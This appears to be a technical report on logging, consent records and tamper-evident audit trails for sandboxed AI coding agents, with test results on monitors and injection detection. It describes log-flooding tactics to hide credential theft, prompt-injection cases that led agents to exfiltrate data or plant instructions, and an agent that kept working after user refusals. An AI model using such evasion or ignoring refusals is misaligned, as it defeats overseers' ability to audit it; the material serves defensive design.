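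The draft marks each automatic approval with `auto=true`, the source of the proposal and the setting that allowed it. It leaves a separate event type for later, so these approvals are still logged as `CONFIG:APPROVED`, and a simple count of approvals would mix the prover's with people's. A simple count of rejections would also include some that no person made, because the gateway automatically rejects an older proposal when an agent submits a newer one for the same host, port and program.

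A model can also act as the reviewer. OpenShell's outline of the feature allows either a person or a reviewer agent to judge proposals with findings, and in the Auto-review mode of OpenAI's Codex, a model checks requests to go beyond the sandbox. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that action, but OpenAI notes that the retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again. The log should record the user's approval and the model's denial as separate decisions about the same action.

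When a model makes the decision, the record needs the version of the model and of its instructions, which both OpenAI and Anthropic let customers change. It should also identify the earlier consent that the model relied on. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the 52 real actions in a test set of actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorize a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's history.

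### How long an approval lasts

The words on a button are a poor guide to the length of an approval. NVIDIA's NemoClaw shows blocked connections to an operator, who can press a key to approve one "for the current session". NVIDIA's pages have described the duration differently:

- In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* gave the end of the approval as the moment the sandbox stops.
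- A page updated on 12 June, NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval*, says that approvals survive restarts and disappear when someone destroys and recreates the sandbox.
- By August, NVIDIA had changed the first page to agree with the second.

Under the August wording, the newest, an approval lasts as long as the sandbox instance. The change may reflect new behaviour or a corrected description. Someone who restarts a sandbox every morning for three weeks would have to approve the same host every day under the May wording, but only once under the August wording. A consent record should state the event that ends the approval, because "session" could mean either a single run of the sandbox or the life of the instance.

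| Common label | Example | What it permits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Override of a denial in Codex | One retry of the same action | The retry |
| This session | Approved endpoint in NemoClaw | Repeated requests to the endpoint | Destruction of the sandbox |
| Always | Allow-rule in Claude Code's settings | Every matching command | A change to the settings |

NVIDIA's security testers recommend requiring approval for every instance of an action that would otherwise break the sandbox's isolation, such as a new network connection. They write that "allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control". Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* explains why, using the example of `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that run when a user opens a terminal. The user may approve one legitimate change to the file, and if the tool remembers the answer, an attacker can later use the same permission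 to add a malicious command. NVIDIA's own product, NemoClaw, does not follow this advice, because its approvals are run-many.

If the sandbox asked every time, people would again leave prompts unread, since a build may contact the same package server hundreds of times. The testers therefore keep manual approval for rare cases outside the narrow allowlist they recommend. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly advises users to adjust the sandbox's limits when too many ordinary actions need review. Keeping prompts for rare cases seems better, because people are unlikely to give a standing rule enough thought during a task. If a product does create a standing rule from a click, later connection and swap records should include the consent decision's ID so that a reviewer can count the requests it permitted.

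Standing rules can be very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that allows shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every use of an interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows any command. A log that records "allowed by user's rule" for such a command should also include the rule's text and when the user wrote it.

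Revocation may not take effect immediately. When OpenShell loads a new policy, it closes reusable HTTP connections so that the next request is checked against the new rules. A raw stream, which the proxy relays without reading individual requests, apparently keeps its permission until the connection ends. A revocation record should therefore give the time of the decision and the time the last connection under the old rule closed.

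Refusals have a scope too. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the user could not tell whether its new method respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users choose between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out anything that needs the password. If the log records only "denied", a reader can't tell which of these the user meant.

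### How often people approve

The often-quoted figure that users accept 93% of permission prompts comes from one clause in Anthropic's article on how it built auto mode. It covers Claude Code users answering manual prompts. Anthropic does not say how many users or prompts it counted, over what period, or for what kinds of action. The figure was public by 26 March 2026, when the blog gu-log (2026) quoted it as evidence that the prompts were "theater".

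In August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%. Neither this article nor the earlier one explains how the company counted, so the difference between the two figures may not be a real rise. The rate also doesn't measure how carefully people read the prompts. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. A careless reviewer who refused 30 harmless prompts at random and approved the rest, including all 10 dangerous ones, would approve 97%.

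Anthropic commissioned an experiment that gives better evidence because the correct decision was known. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

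These people had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Each saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace manual prompts. But the detection rate is so low that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

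People describe their own behaviour favourably. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, another third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. The respondents were volunteers reporting on themselves, and the researchers think more of them had probably become less careful than said so.

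Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 36% for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, and 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

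Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved or rejected each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own rules about consequences. The rules participants wrote stopped less overreach than either alternative. Most of these rules were set to "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt, and a person then approved most of the overreaching actions.

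### What a recorded click proves

Whether an approval shows informed consent matters most after something has gone wrong, when a company may want to know if the developer accepted the risk. An approval is some evidence of this, because the host prompted the developer before it opened the access, the command or rule was on the screen, and the developer agreed when they could have refused. People refuse when a question engages them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, and 76.6% of the practitioners in Salerno's survey check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. A high approval rate may mean that most requests are harmless.

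Displaying a command is clearly not enough to make people understand it, since 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command shown on their screens. The text may also be misleading when the agent wrote part of it. One of Salerno's interviewees approved an action expecting one result and then saw the agent do something else. A click is therefore good evidence that an account authorized a policy change, but weak evidence that a person understood it.

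The circumstances of the answer can strengthen or weaken that evidence. Suppose two records show that a developer approved write access to a repository. In the first, it was the only prompt in an hour, and the developer opened the full rule and answered after 28 seconds. In the second, it was the sixtieth prompt of the session, and the developer approved it with eleven others less than a second after they appeared. To tell these apart, a reviewer needs the exact screen, the time between display and answer, the number of earlier prompts, and whether the person opened the details or approved several requests together. The user's latest instruction to the agent would also help, because a request that makes sense for one task may be suspicious in another.

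No response-time threshold separates considered consent from habitual approval. A developer can recognize a familiar command at a glance, and a long delay may only mean that they were away from the desk. The same uncertainty affects software that learns from past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, so fifty quick approvals are not a good reason to create a standing rule.

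## Lost records, retention and privacy

A consent record is useful only if it reaches the log and stays there. If the logger drops a record before hashing it, the hash chain remains valid even though the log is incomplete. Even without an attacker, an overloaded queue, a full disk or a routine clean-up can cause records to be lost.

NVIDIA's marketing page *Which AI agent sandbox logs every outbound network call an agent makes* (2026) promises that OpenShell records every outbound connection attempt. The company's technical documentation calls log collection "best-effort" and doesn't guarantee a complete history. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the proxy may create a record of every attempt and the logging system may then lose some of those records.

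### Where OpenShell can lose a record

OpenShell's supervisor can send a record to its console output, a file and the gateway. The limits below come from NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs* and its page on JSON export.

| Copy of the record | Limit | What goes missing at the limit | When the whole copy disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console output | Queue of 1,024 lines | New lines | Depends on the container platform |
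| Files, when OpenShell runs on Docker | 64 MiB of memory; three daily files per format | Probably new records, until OpenShell deletes an old file | When the sandbox stops |
| Gateway's buffer | 2,000 lines per sandbox | The oldest lines | When the gateway restarts or someone deletes the sandbox |

Diagnostic messages, short-format records and JSON records share the console queue. With JSON turned on, each event takes two lines, so the queue holds at most 512 events. When the queue is full, OpenShell drops new lines so that a slow log never delays enforcement.

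On Docker, stopping a sandbox removes the supervisor's container and the log files in its temporary storage, so a user who stops it at once after noticing something suspicious may lose the evidence. Copying the files first is difficult because Docker's copy command cannot read this storage while it is in use, and the supervisor's default image has no shell. NVIDIA advises operators to send the records to an outside store while the sandbox is running.

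### Flooding the log

A workload can exploit these limits by deliberately triggering denied connections, since each one takes almost no effort and produces a record. OpenShell limits how many denials it adds to its performance traces, but NVIDIA says it still emits every audit record. At 100 denials a second, one line each, a workload could replace the gateway's entire buffer in 20 seconds.

The best time for an attacker to flood the log depends on which records the system discards. The gateway's buffer discards old lines, so an attacker would steal first and then flood the log. The console queue discards new lines, so the flood would have to start before the theft and continue during it. If the platform could take 5,000 lines a second and the workload generated 10,000, the queue would fill in about a fifth of a second, and about half of all later lines would be lost.

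The files take longer to fill. NVIDIA's sample record of a denied connection takes about 1,180 bytes as compact JSON, plus about 140 for a short-format line. About 51,000 denials would fill 64 MiB, which takes less than nine minutes at 100 denials a second. The space could then stay full for two or three days, until the daily rotation deletes that day's files. These figures are calculated from the documented limits, not measured in tests.

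After a flood of denied connections, the surviving records would include thousands of denials, so the user would know that something was wrong but might not know which credential the workload had used in the meantime. A logger can reduce this risk by giving credential swaps, consent decisions and policy changes their own queue, which denied connections cannot fill. It can also merge repeated denials into one record with a count and the first and last times. If it merges only denials for the same host name, a workload could get around this by requesting a different name each time, so the logger should also be able to merge denials by program and reason.

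The proxy can also slow the workload. Under an optional enhancement to NIST's AU-5, the control for audit logging failures, the system rejects or delays network traffic above the volume its log storage can handle.

### Stopping or continuing when logging fails

The main text of AU-5, in SP 800-53, requires an organization to alert named people or roles within a set time when logging fails, and to take any further actions it has chosen. The organization must choose these actions in advance, and NIST's examples include overwriting the oldest records and shutting down the system. A separate enhancement calls for a full or partial shutdown unless another way of logging is available.

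HashiCorp Vault refuses to serve requests if audit devices are enabled and none of them can write. The argument for this is strongest when an action is hard to undo. Nobody can take back a credential once a thief has it, and if a deletion goes unrecorded, the user may have no way to find out what caused it. Refusing requests also removes the incentive to attack the log, because a workload that disables logging loses its own access.

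OpenShell keeps running when logging fails, so a full disk or a broken collector does not interrupt everyone's work. If the proxy stopped instead, a workload could cause an outage by flooding the log, and people who could not work might switch off the protection. A failure at GitLab, a platform for hosting and building software, illustrates the disruption, although it involved a sandbox and not a log. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) reports that a change to the default settings in June left new and uncustomized projects unable to start agents with the sandbox on, because the sandbox's proxy could not handle WebSocket connections.

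The choice need not be the same for every event. OpenShell rejects web requests with a 503 error when the queue for its content filters is full. A proxy could apply a similar rule to logging the riskiest events. It could save the record of a credential swap to disk before inserting the credential, and refuse the swap if the save fails, but let ordinary reads without credentials continue. This seems the best default for a personal computer, because the user can still install packages while the log is down, but the agent cannot use the user's accounts without a record.

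Buffering gives an operator time to fix the problem before having to choose. Dynatrace's monitoring software runs a program on each computer that resends logs if the receiver doesn't acknowledge them, and drops them after 24 hours without an acknowledgement. Dynatrace warns that the queue grows if a computer keeps producing logs faster than the receiver can process them.

### GitLab's runs without a sandbox

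When a sandbox fails to start, its proxy records nothing, and the empty log can look like that of a session with no network activity. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* documents this kind of failure for GitLab's automated agent tasks, called flows. GitLab runs flows as jobs on a build machine, normally inside Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, which limits their file access and checks network requests against a list of approved domains.

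If the sandbox runtime is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, GitLab by default runs the flow anyway. The job log then contains a warning ending in "running command directly without sandbox". The network policy does not apply, so the flow can contact any destination the build machine can reach. An administrator who checked only the policy would see a short list of allowed domains and could not tell that it wasn't being enforced.

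GitLab removes the temporary pipeline that runs a flow once the flow is complete, so an operator who relies on the warning should save it somewhere permanent. Administrators can instead set GitLab to fail the job when the sandbox is unavailable. But this setting only checks for a command called `srt` inside the job, and a project that supplies its own image or setup script controls what that command does. GitLab acknowledges that the setting cannot guarantee isolation for such projects.

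A security timeline can avoid the ambiguity by starting each session with a record of the guest's ID, the policy version, and confirmation that the proxy is listening and that traffic has no other route out. OpenShell writes part of this when its proxy and SSH server are ready. It also raises a medium-severity event if it has to skip a requested file restriction, "so the degradation is not silent", according to NVIDIA.

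### Making gaps visible

A sequence number reveals a lost record only if the logger assigns it before the record enters a queue. If the program that empties the queue assigns the numbers, it will number the surviving records consecutively and leave no gap.

OpenShell restarts its record numbering with each inspected web request, so some losses leave no visible gap. If a request produces three records and the second is lost, the reader sees 1 and 3. If the third is lost, or all three are, the remaining numbers look complete. A single running count for the whole workspace would reveal either loss as soon as a later record arrived.

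The record that closes a session should include the final sequence number, because no later record will reveal a gap. Heartbeats, the regular records that guard against a shortened log, can also carry a running total of the records the logger has dropped. The following log is invented and has a heartbeat every minute.

| Time | Number | Record | Dropped so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | 501 | Heartbeat | 0 |
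| 14:00:20 | 502 | Denied connection | 0 |
| 14:01:00 | 1,940 | Heartbeat | 1,437 |
| 14:03:00 | 1,941 | Heartbeat | 1,437 |

The 1,437 records numbered 503 to 1,939 are missing. The logger's total of dropped records matches, so the logger recorded the loss as it happened, and the likely cause is overload. If the total had still been 0, the records would have been lost after leaving the logger, perhaps through disk damage or deletion. The heartbeat for 14:02 is also missing, but there is no gap in the numbers where it should be, so the logger never created it. The computer may have been asleep, or someone may have suspended the logger.

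The logger should keep the total of lost records in memory and include it in the next record that gets through, because a separate warning sent to a full queue could also be lost. OpenShell's gateway warns a reader who has fallen behind that it has skipped lines. If a reader reconnects and asks for lines the gateway has already discarded, the gateway ends the stream with an error. NVIDIA also provides loss metrics for the gateway's own JSON file, but that file leaves out the supervisors' connection records.

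Cisco treats a failure to deliver logs as a security event. DefenseClaw, its gateway for monitoring agents, can write a high-severity record with the action `sink-failure` when a sink (a destination for logs) fails. That alert has to reach a destination that still works. If the logger is too broken to report its own failure, an outside collector that raises an alarm when heartbeats stop would still detect the problem.

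### How much space the log needs

Metadata takes up little disk space, but content takes up more. The estimate below assumes that an agent makes 10,000 web requests in a working day, 1,000 of them to a model provider, and that each request produces three metadata records of 1,200 bytes, about the size of NVIDIA's sample. The model requests are large because the agent typically resends the whole conversation each time. All sizes are before compression.

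| | Metadata | Request bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed volume per day | 30,000 records of 1.2 kB | 1,000 model requests of 400 kB; 9,000 others of 5 kB |
| One working day | 36 MB | 445 MB |
| 250 working days | 9 GB | 111 GB |

Most of the second column is repeated text. If each model request adds only 4 kB of new text, a logger that stores each message only once would need about 50 MB a day. If the logger also saved responses, it would store every package the agent downloads.

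Even the metadata would soon fill the 64 MiB of temporary storage that OpenShell uses on Docker. With the short-format lines included, it comes to about 40 MB a day, so a sandbox running continuously at this rate would run out of space on the second day, even without an attack.

### Metadata or content

Suppose the timeline contains a 38 kB POST request to GitHub's service for sharing snippets of text. The metadata includes the program, time, size and credential, but only the body would show whether the agent shared a harmless example or part of a customer database. If it shared customer data, the company would need the body, or another copy of its contents, to identify the customers to notify.

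A log with full content keeps all the source code, prompts and personal data that the proxy would otherwise forward without storing. It can also contain passwords from old configuration files that the host never replaced with placeholders. Logging responses is risky too, because a successful login often returns a new token. A thief who copied such a log could get more from it than from breaking into any single workspace.

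Pirch and colleagues want agents to log many kinds of event, from prompt construction to credential access, but conclude that logging must be selective because the records may contain sensitive data. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point to Google's advice on agents, which treats logs as a target for attackers and calls for separate protection.

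Several products leave content out of their records. A sample configuration for OpenClaw, an open-source general-purpose agent, sets `captureContent` to `false`. OpenShell's records of filtered WebSocket messages never include the messages themselves, and its gateway's records of changes omit request and response bodies.

Metadata can be sensitive as well. Host names and times may reveal that a developer is looking for another job or working at night, and a path may contain a customer's name. Metadata is still the better default, because leaking it is much less damaging than leaking content, and it is enough to answer most of the first questions in an investigation, such as which service the workload contacted and with which credential.

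A host could save content only when something suspicious happens, such as a placeholder in a request to the wrong service or a large upload to a new destination. It could hold the last few minutes of request bodies in memory and write them to disk only if an alert follows. This would miss a theft that triggered no alert. The host could also store a hash of each body, which takes less space than the body itself. An investigator could later use the hash to check whether a particular file left the guest, but only if the workload sent the file unchanged and with no other data in the body.

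### Redaction, access and deletion

Redaction works best before the logger writes anything, because a secret that has reached a backup is hard to remove. The proxy can search for the exact values of the credentials it manages and for the standard prefixes that many services put on their tokens. Neither method catches an ordinary password, a person's name or a secret that a program has encoded. Logging only a fixed list of fields is safer. OpenShell does something similar with the filters that operators can add. It records a validated code for the filter's decision and leaves out any free text that the filter supplies.

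Access to the log should depend on what a person needs. A developer may need the metadata for their own workspaces, while reading saved content could require a second person's approval and be logged too. On a personal computer, where malware may run under the user's own account, the host can encrypt saved content with a public key while the matching private key stays on another device. The logger can then add content that nobody can read on that computer.

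Deleting a record from the middle of a hash chain looks like tampering. The logger can avoid this by storing encrypted content separately and putting only its hash in the chain. Deleting the content or its encryption key then leaves the chain intact. To delete old metadata, the logger can remove a block of records from the beginning of the log and keep the block's last hash as the new starting value. An outside collector and any backups need the same deletion schedule, or the deleted records will remain there.

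### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duty for AI systems, but the duty covers only high-risk systems, a category defined mainly by use, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers, who develop the system or put it on the market under their name, and deployers, who use it, to retain the automatically generated logs that they control. They must retain them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

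These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

These provisions do not cover ordinary use of a coding agent on a desktop computer. Writing software is not in itself a high-risk use, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A company that uses a coding agent to build a high-risk system has duties concerning that system's logs, but those logs are separate from the agent's security timeline.

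Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer that logs developers' activity must not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose of the logs requires. The regulation does not cover purely personal or household activity, so a person working on a private project can choose how long to keep the logs. Keeping metadata for a year is reasonable because a stolen token may go unnoticed for months. Saved content can usually be deleted after a week or two.

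## Controlled tests of agent logging and misuse detection

Most controlled tests of agent logging use research prototypes and examine one part of the design at a time. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes something close to the whole design, with a microVM, a host proxy that swaps placeholders, and a signed record of each decision. It states that, as far as its developers know, neither OpenShell nor Anthropic's sandbox runtime ships with a record of its decisions that a third party can verify.

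### The cost of a tamper-evident log

Bindschaedler and colleagues added the layers of Agent Flight Recorder one at a time to measure the overhead of each. In the main test, a program generated 10,000 tool calls resembling a long agent session. The researchers logged them in each configuration on an Apple computer with 16 GB of memory and repeated the test 30 times.

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99% of events take less than | Size per event |
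|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured records in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 bytes |
| With signed anchors | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 bytes |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds (µs) to record an event, compared with 20 µs for plain logging. The paper describes the 48 µs as added time, but the increase is only about 27 µs. A busy workspace might produce 30,000 records a day, which would take the full system only about 1.4 seconds to record.

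The overhead is uneven, however, because the recorder builds a Merkle tree and signs an anchor after every 100 events. This takes up to about 30 milliseconds, excluding the time to send the anchor to a blockchain. A proxy that did this work before forwarding a request would delay one request in every hundred, so the work should run in the background.

The generated events only approximated a coding session, so the researchers also replayed five recorded sessions of SWE-agent, a coding agent, through the same configurations. In these replays, the full system took about 14 µs longer per event than plain logging. The recorded sessions are closer to one user's workspace, but they contain only 38 events in total.

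To estimate anchoring fees, the researchers measured the computation that 100 transactions used on a test network and applied assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At 30,000 records a day, that is about $2,070 a day on Ethereum or 70 cents on the cheaper network.

A stricter system blocks each action until its record is safe. *Airlock* (2026) tests such a system against unmodified OpenShell, with OpenClaw as the agent. When Airlock's ledger is on, each new HTTPS connection waits until the system has anchored its record. With the ledger off, calls to the language model took more than 70% of total time in both systems. A short wait for each connection may therefore matter little to the user, especially since one connection can carry many requests.

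### Tampering and lost records

Bindschaedler and colleagues also attacked their own log. They edited and deleted entries, swapped neighbouring ones, and created forks, in which a second recorder continues the log with a different history. They tried each attack at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The plain log detected none of the attacks. The hash chain detected every swap, and adding Merkle trees exposed the changes to the final entry that the chain had missed. Only the anchored version detected the forks, including all ten. No configuration raised a false alarm.

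The edits and deletions apparently left the later hashes unchanged, so the chain's 90% detection rate does not apply to an attacker who rebuilds those hashes. The forks are a better test of how the chain handles that attacker. These results follow almost directly from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the prototype implements it correctly.

The prototype ran on the same host as the agent, and its threat model assumes that an attacker eventually takes over that host.

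Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested a logger called Nitro under much heavier load in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*. Nitro runs inside the Linux kernel using eBPF, a feature that lets administrators load small, checked programs into the kernel. It records 68 kinds of system call and changes its signing key after every record. Because Nitro runs on the machine under attack, it relies on discarding old keys to protect the records written before the attacker gained control.

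The researchers ran seven stress tests on virtual machines with 36 processor cores and repeated each test 30 times. They compared Nitro with QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger, and with eAudit, a fast logger that has no cryptographic protection. They also built a version of eAudit that signs its records. The table gives the share of records each logger lost in three of the tests.

| Logger | Compiling the Linux kernel | Simulated mail server | Repeated reads and writes |
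|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 30.9% | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with signatures | 9.8% | 35.7% | 52.1% |
| eAudit | 0% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | 0% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

Adding signatures to eAudit raised its worst loss in these tests from about 5% to 52%. Nitro avoided this by signing records separately on each core and moving them out of the kernel less often. A developer who adds a hash chain to an existing proxy log should therefore measure the losses again under load. The percentages do not apply to a proxy, which writes a few records per request instead of one for each system call. Compiling the kernel is the test most like a developer's work, though few workspaces have the 36 cores used here.

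Zhao and colleagues ran two tampering tests, 20 times each. In the first, they cut off the log at a random point among the 25 relevant system calls left by an exploit for a 2017 kernel flaw. The second used recorded events from a break-in through the Firefox browser. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the records still intact. Both tests involved records that Nitro had already signed, so they give no evidence about an attacker who stops the logger before it records anything.

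### Observers in the kernel

A boundary proxy records little about the programs behind a connection, so several research groups have used eBPF to record more. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attaches one set of probes to the guest's encryption library to copy the agent's messages to and from its model in readable form, and uses other probes to record system calls. It then matches the two streams by checking which process started which, how close together in time the events were, and whether text from the model's response, such as a file name, reappears in a system call.

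In one test of AgentSight, a README file directed a coding agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent uploaded the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model read the merged events and concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. This single case shows that the method can work, but it does not provide a detection or false-alarm rate.

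AgentSight follows only processes that descend from the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels every file and network socket that the agent's processes touch, so it can follow activity through unrelated programs. In the first test, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour. The system's scheduler later ran the script, which opened a shell for remote control, and AgentLoupe traced the shell back to the original request. In the second test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, and an agent in a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions.

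The researchers argue that AgentSight's design would cause it to miss both links, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work. They also have not measured how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events or loses a real link.

They compared the delay that each tool adds. Both groups gave Claude Code similar tasks, but they used different versions of the agent and different machines.

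| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, retest | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The original figures are averages of three runs and the later ones are averages of five, and neither paper reports the spread between runs. The model's response time varies so much that differences of one or two points mean little. For example, compiling appeared to be 0.1% faster with AgentLoupe when its labels were switched off.

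Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested file tracking more systematically in *Agent-Warden*. An agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an independent program later read it. Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of four set-ups, which combined two kinds of processor with two ways of storing its tracking labels. A trace from Langfuse, which records what the agent application reports, did not connect the later read to the agent. Agent-Warden slowed an artificial workload of 1,000 rapid cycles of starting programs and handling files by 0.2% to 3.5%, though the lowest figure is well within the variation between runs. It does not track network connections, and a restart erases its labels.

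### Kernel observers and the boundary proxy

All three observers ran in the same kernel as the agent. Cui and colleagues state that the kernel and the program that loads the probes must be sound. An operator can watch a container from the host, but for a virtual machine the observer has to run inside the guest, where a workload with administrator rights may be able to stop it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists agents in virtual machines among those that monitoring software on the user's computer cannot reach.

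The table compares an observer inside a virtual machine with a proxy outside it. The comparison is based on how the systems work, because none of these experiments ran both on the same session.

| Event or condition | Kernel observer in the guest | Boundary proxy outside |
|---|---|---|
| A program changes a file or starts another program | Recorded | Not recorded |
| A program unrelated to the agent opens an outside connection | Recorded if the observer looks beyond the agent's processes | Recorded |
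| Content of an encrypted request | Readable if the probes fit the program's encryption library | Readable if the proxy decrypts the traffic |
| Credential swap or consent decision | Not recorded | Recorded |
| Workload gains root in the guest | Later records are unreliable | Records stay reliable while the host is sound |

The scheduled shell in AgentLoupe's test shows how a boundary proxy and a kernel observer could work together. In the experiment, the shell connected back to the same machine, so a boundary proxy would have recorded nothing. In a real attack, it would connect to the attacker's server, and the proxy would record or refuse that connection, even hours after the agent had finished. Only the kernel observer could link the connection to the script.

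Traffic passing through a proxy can be used to identify the agent that produced it, even if the proxy doesn't decrypt it. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that the AgentPrint system identified agents from encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed or mistaken identifications. This would help to reveal an unexpected agent in a workspace, but not what it was doing.

There is little evidence on how much delay the proxy itself adds. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) estimates that a proxy between agents and their tools added 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per tool call, while the model typically took 2 to 15 seconds per turn. That proxy was built to inject faults, but the researchers turned the faults off for the comparison. Changes in average run time ranged from a 12% decrease to a 21% increase, so ordinary variation obscured the proxy's effect.

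*CapSeal* (2026) comes closer to testing a credential swap. It measures delay and unauthorized use with a broker that uses credentials on the agent's behalf over HTTP and SSH. Direct access was fastest, and CapSeal was faster than the two other brokered systems in the test. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) presents a design for agents that manage servers, but leaves measurements of its gateway's delay and the number of approvals people would face to future experiments. This evidence does not show whether a boundary proxy slows a coding agent more or less than a kernel observer does.

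### Detecting hijacked agents

Network records can be clear evidence when the investigator knows what to look for. *Silent Egress* (2026) uses observed traffic, not the agent's written output, to decide whether data has leaked. In 120 control runs without an attack, the agent never contacted the attacker's server. But the experimenters knew that server's address in advance, and a user reading a timeline usually wouldn't know which address to look for.

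A decoy avoids this problem because any use of it is suspicious. *AgentShield* (2026) adds fake tools that no legitimate task needs and also checks the values that the agent passes to real tools. It was tested in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office tasks and some of the material they read contains an attacker's instructions. Each of four models faced 512 hijacking attempts. AgentShield detected 117 of the 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o mini and all 125 on GPT-5 mini. It raised an alarm in only 25.8% to 36.5% of all attempts, but in most of the others the model had ignored the attacker.

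AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, all with GPT-4o mini, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. This gives some reason to expect few false alarms from a similar signal, a placeholder sent to the wrong host. The comparison is loose because AgentShield checks tool calls, not network traffic. An installed package that steals a file without calling a tool would not trigger AgentShield's decoys.

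*Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a profile of normal sessions from past runs and sends only ambiguous actions to a language model for review. The paper counts an attack as blocked only if the system stops the session at or before the injected action. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the system stopped 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of normal runs on AgentDojo and a related benchmark.

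At those rates, most alarms would still be false if attacks were rare. If one of a user's 1,000 sessions were hijacked, Agent-Sentry would probably stop that session, but it would also interrupt about 49 of the other 999. Coding agents may also be harder to profile than the benchmark's agents, since each new project brings new commands and destinations.

### Language models and people as log readers

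*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on system logs from 51 scenarios, 15 of them harmless. The models had to judge whether an alert was real, or find signs of data theft, a hidden way back into the machine, or a move to another machine. Several models detected data theft well, with few false alarms, but only seven scenarios tested this. On the other tasks, the models often mistook harmless activity for an attack.

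Unusual names and bursts of activity seemed to cause many of the false alarms. Both are common in a coding workspace, for example when an agent installs hundreds of packages. When the models identified a real attack, their explanations were mostly accurate, so a user could reasonably treat a model's alert as a lead to check.

Some models also did better on every task when the raw logs were converted into a shorter list of which program did what to which file or address. The conversion shrank the log of one five-minute data theft from 722,782 lines to 3,917. Larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. The results are encouraging for security timelines, which are already closer to the short form, but the tests used logs of system calls from ordinary Windows and Linux machines. Logging tools on the monitored machines had collected these logs, and each test began with a selected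 stretch, so the models did not have to find the right hour in months of records.

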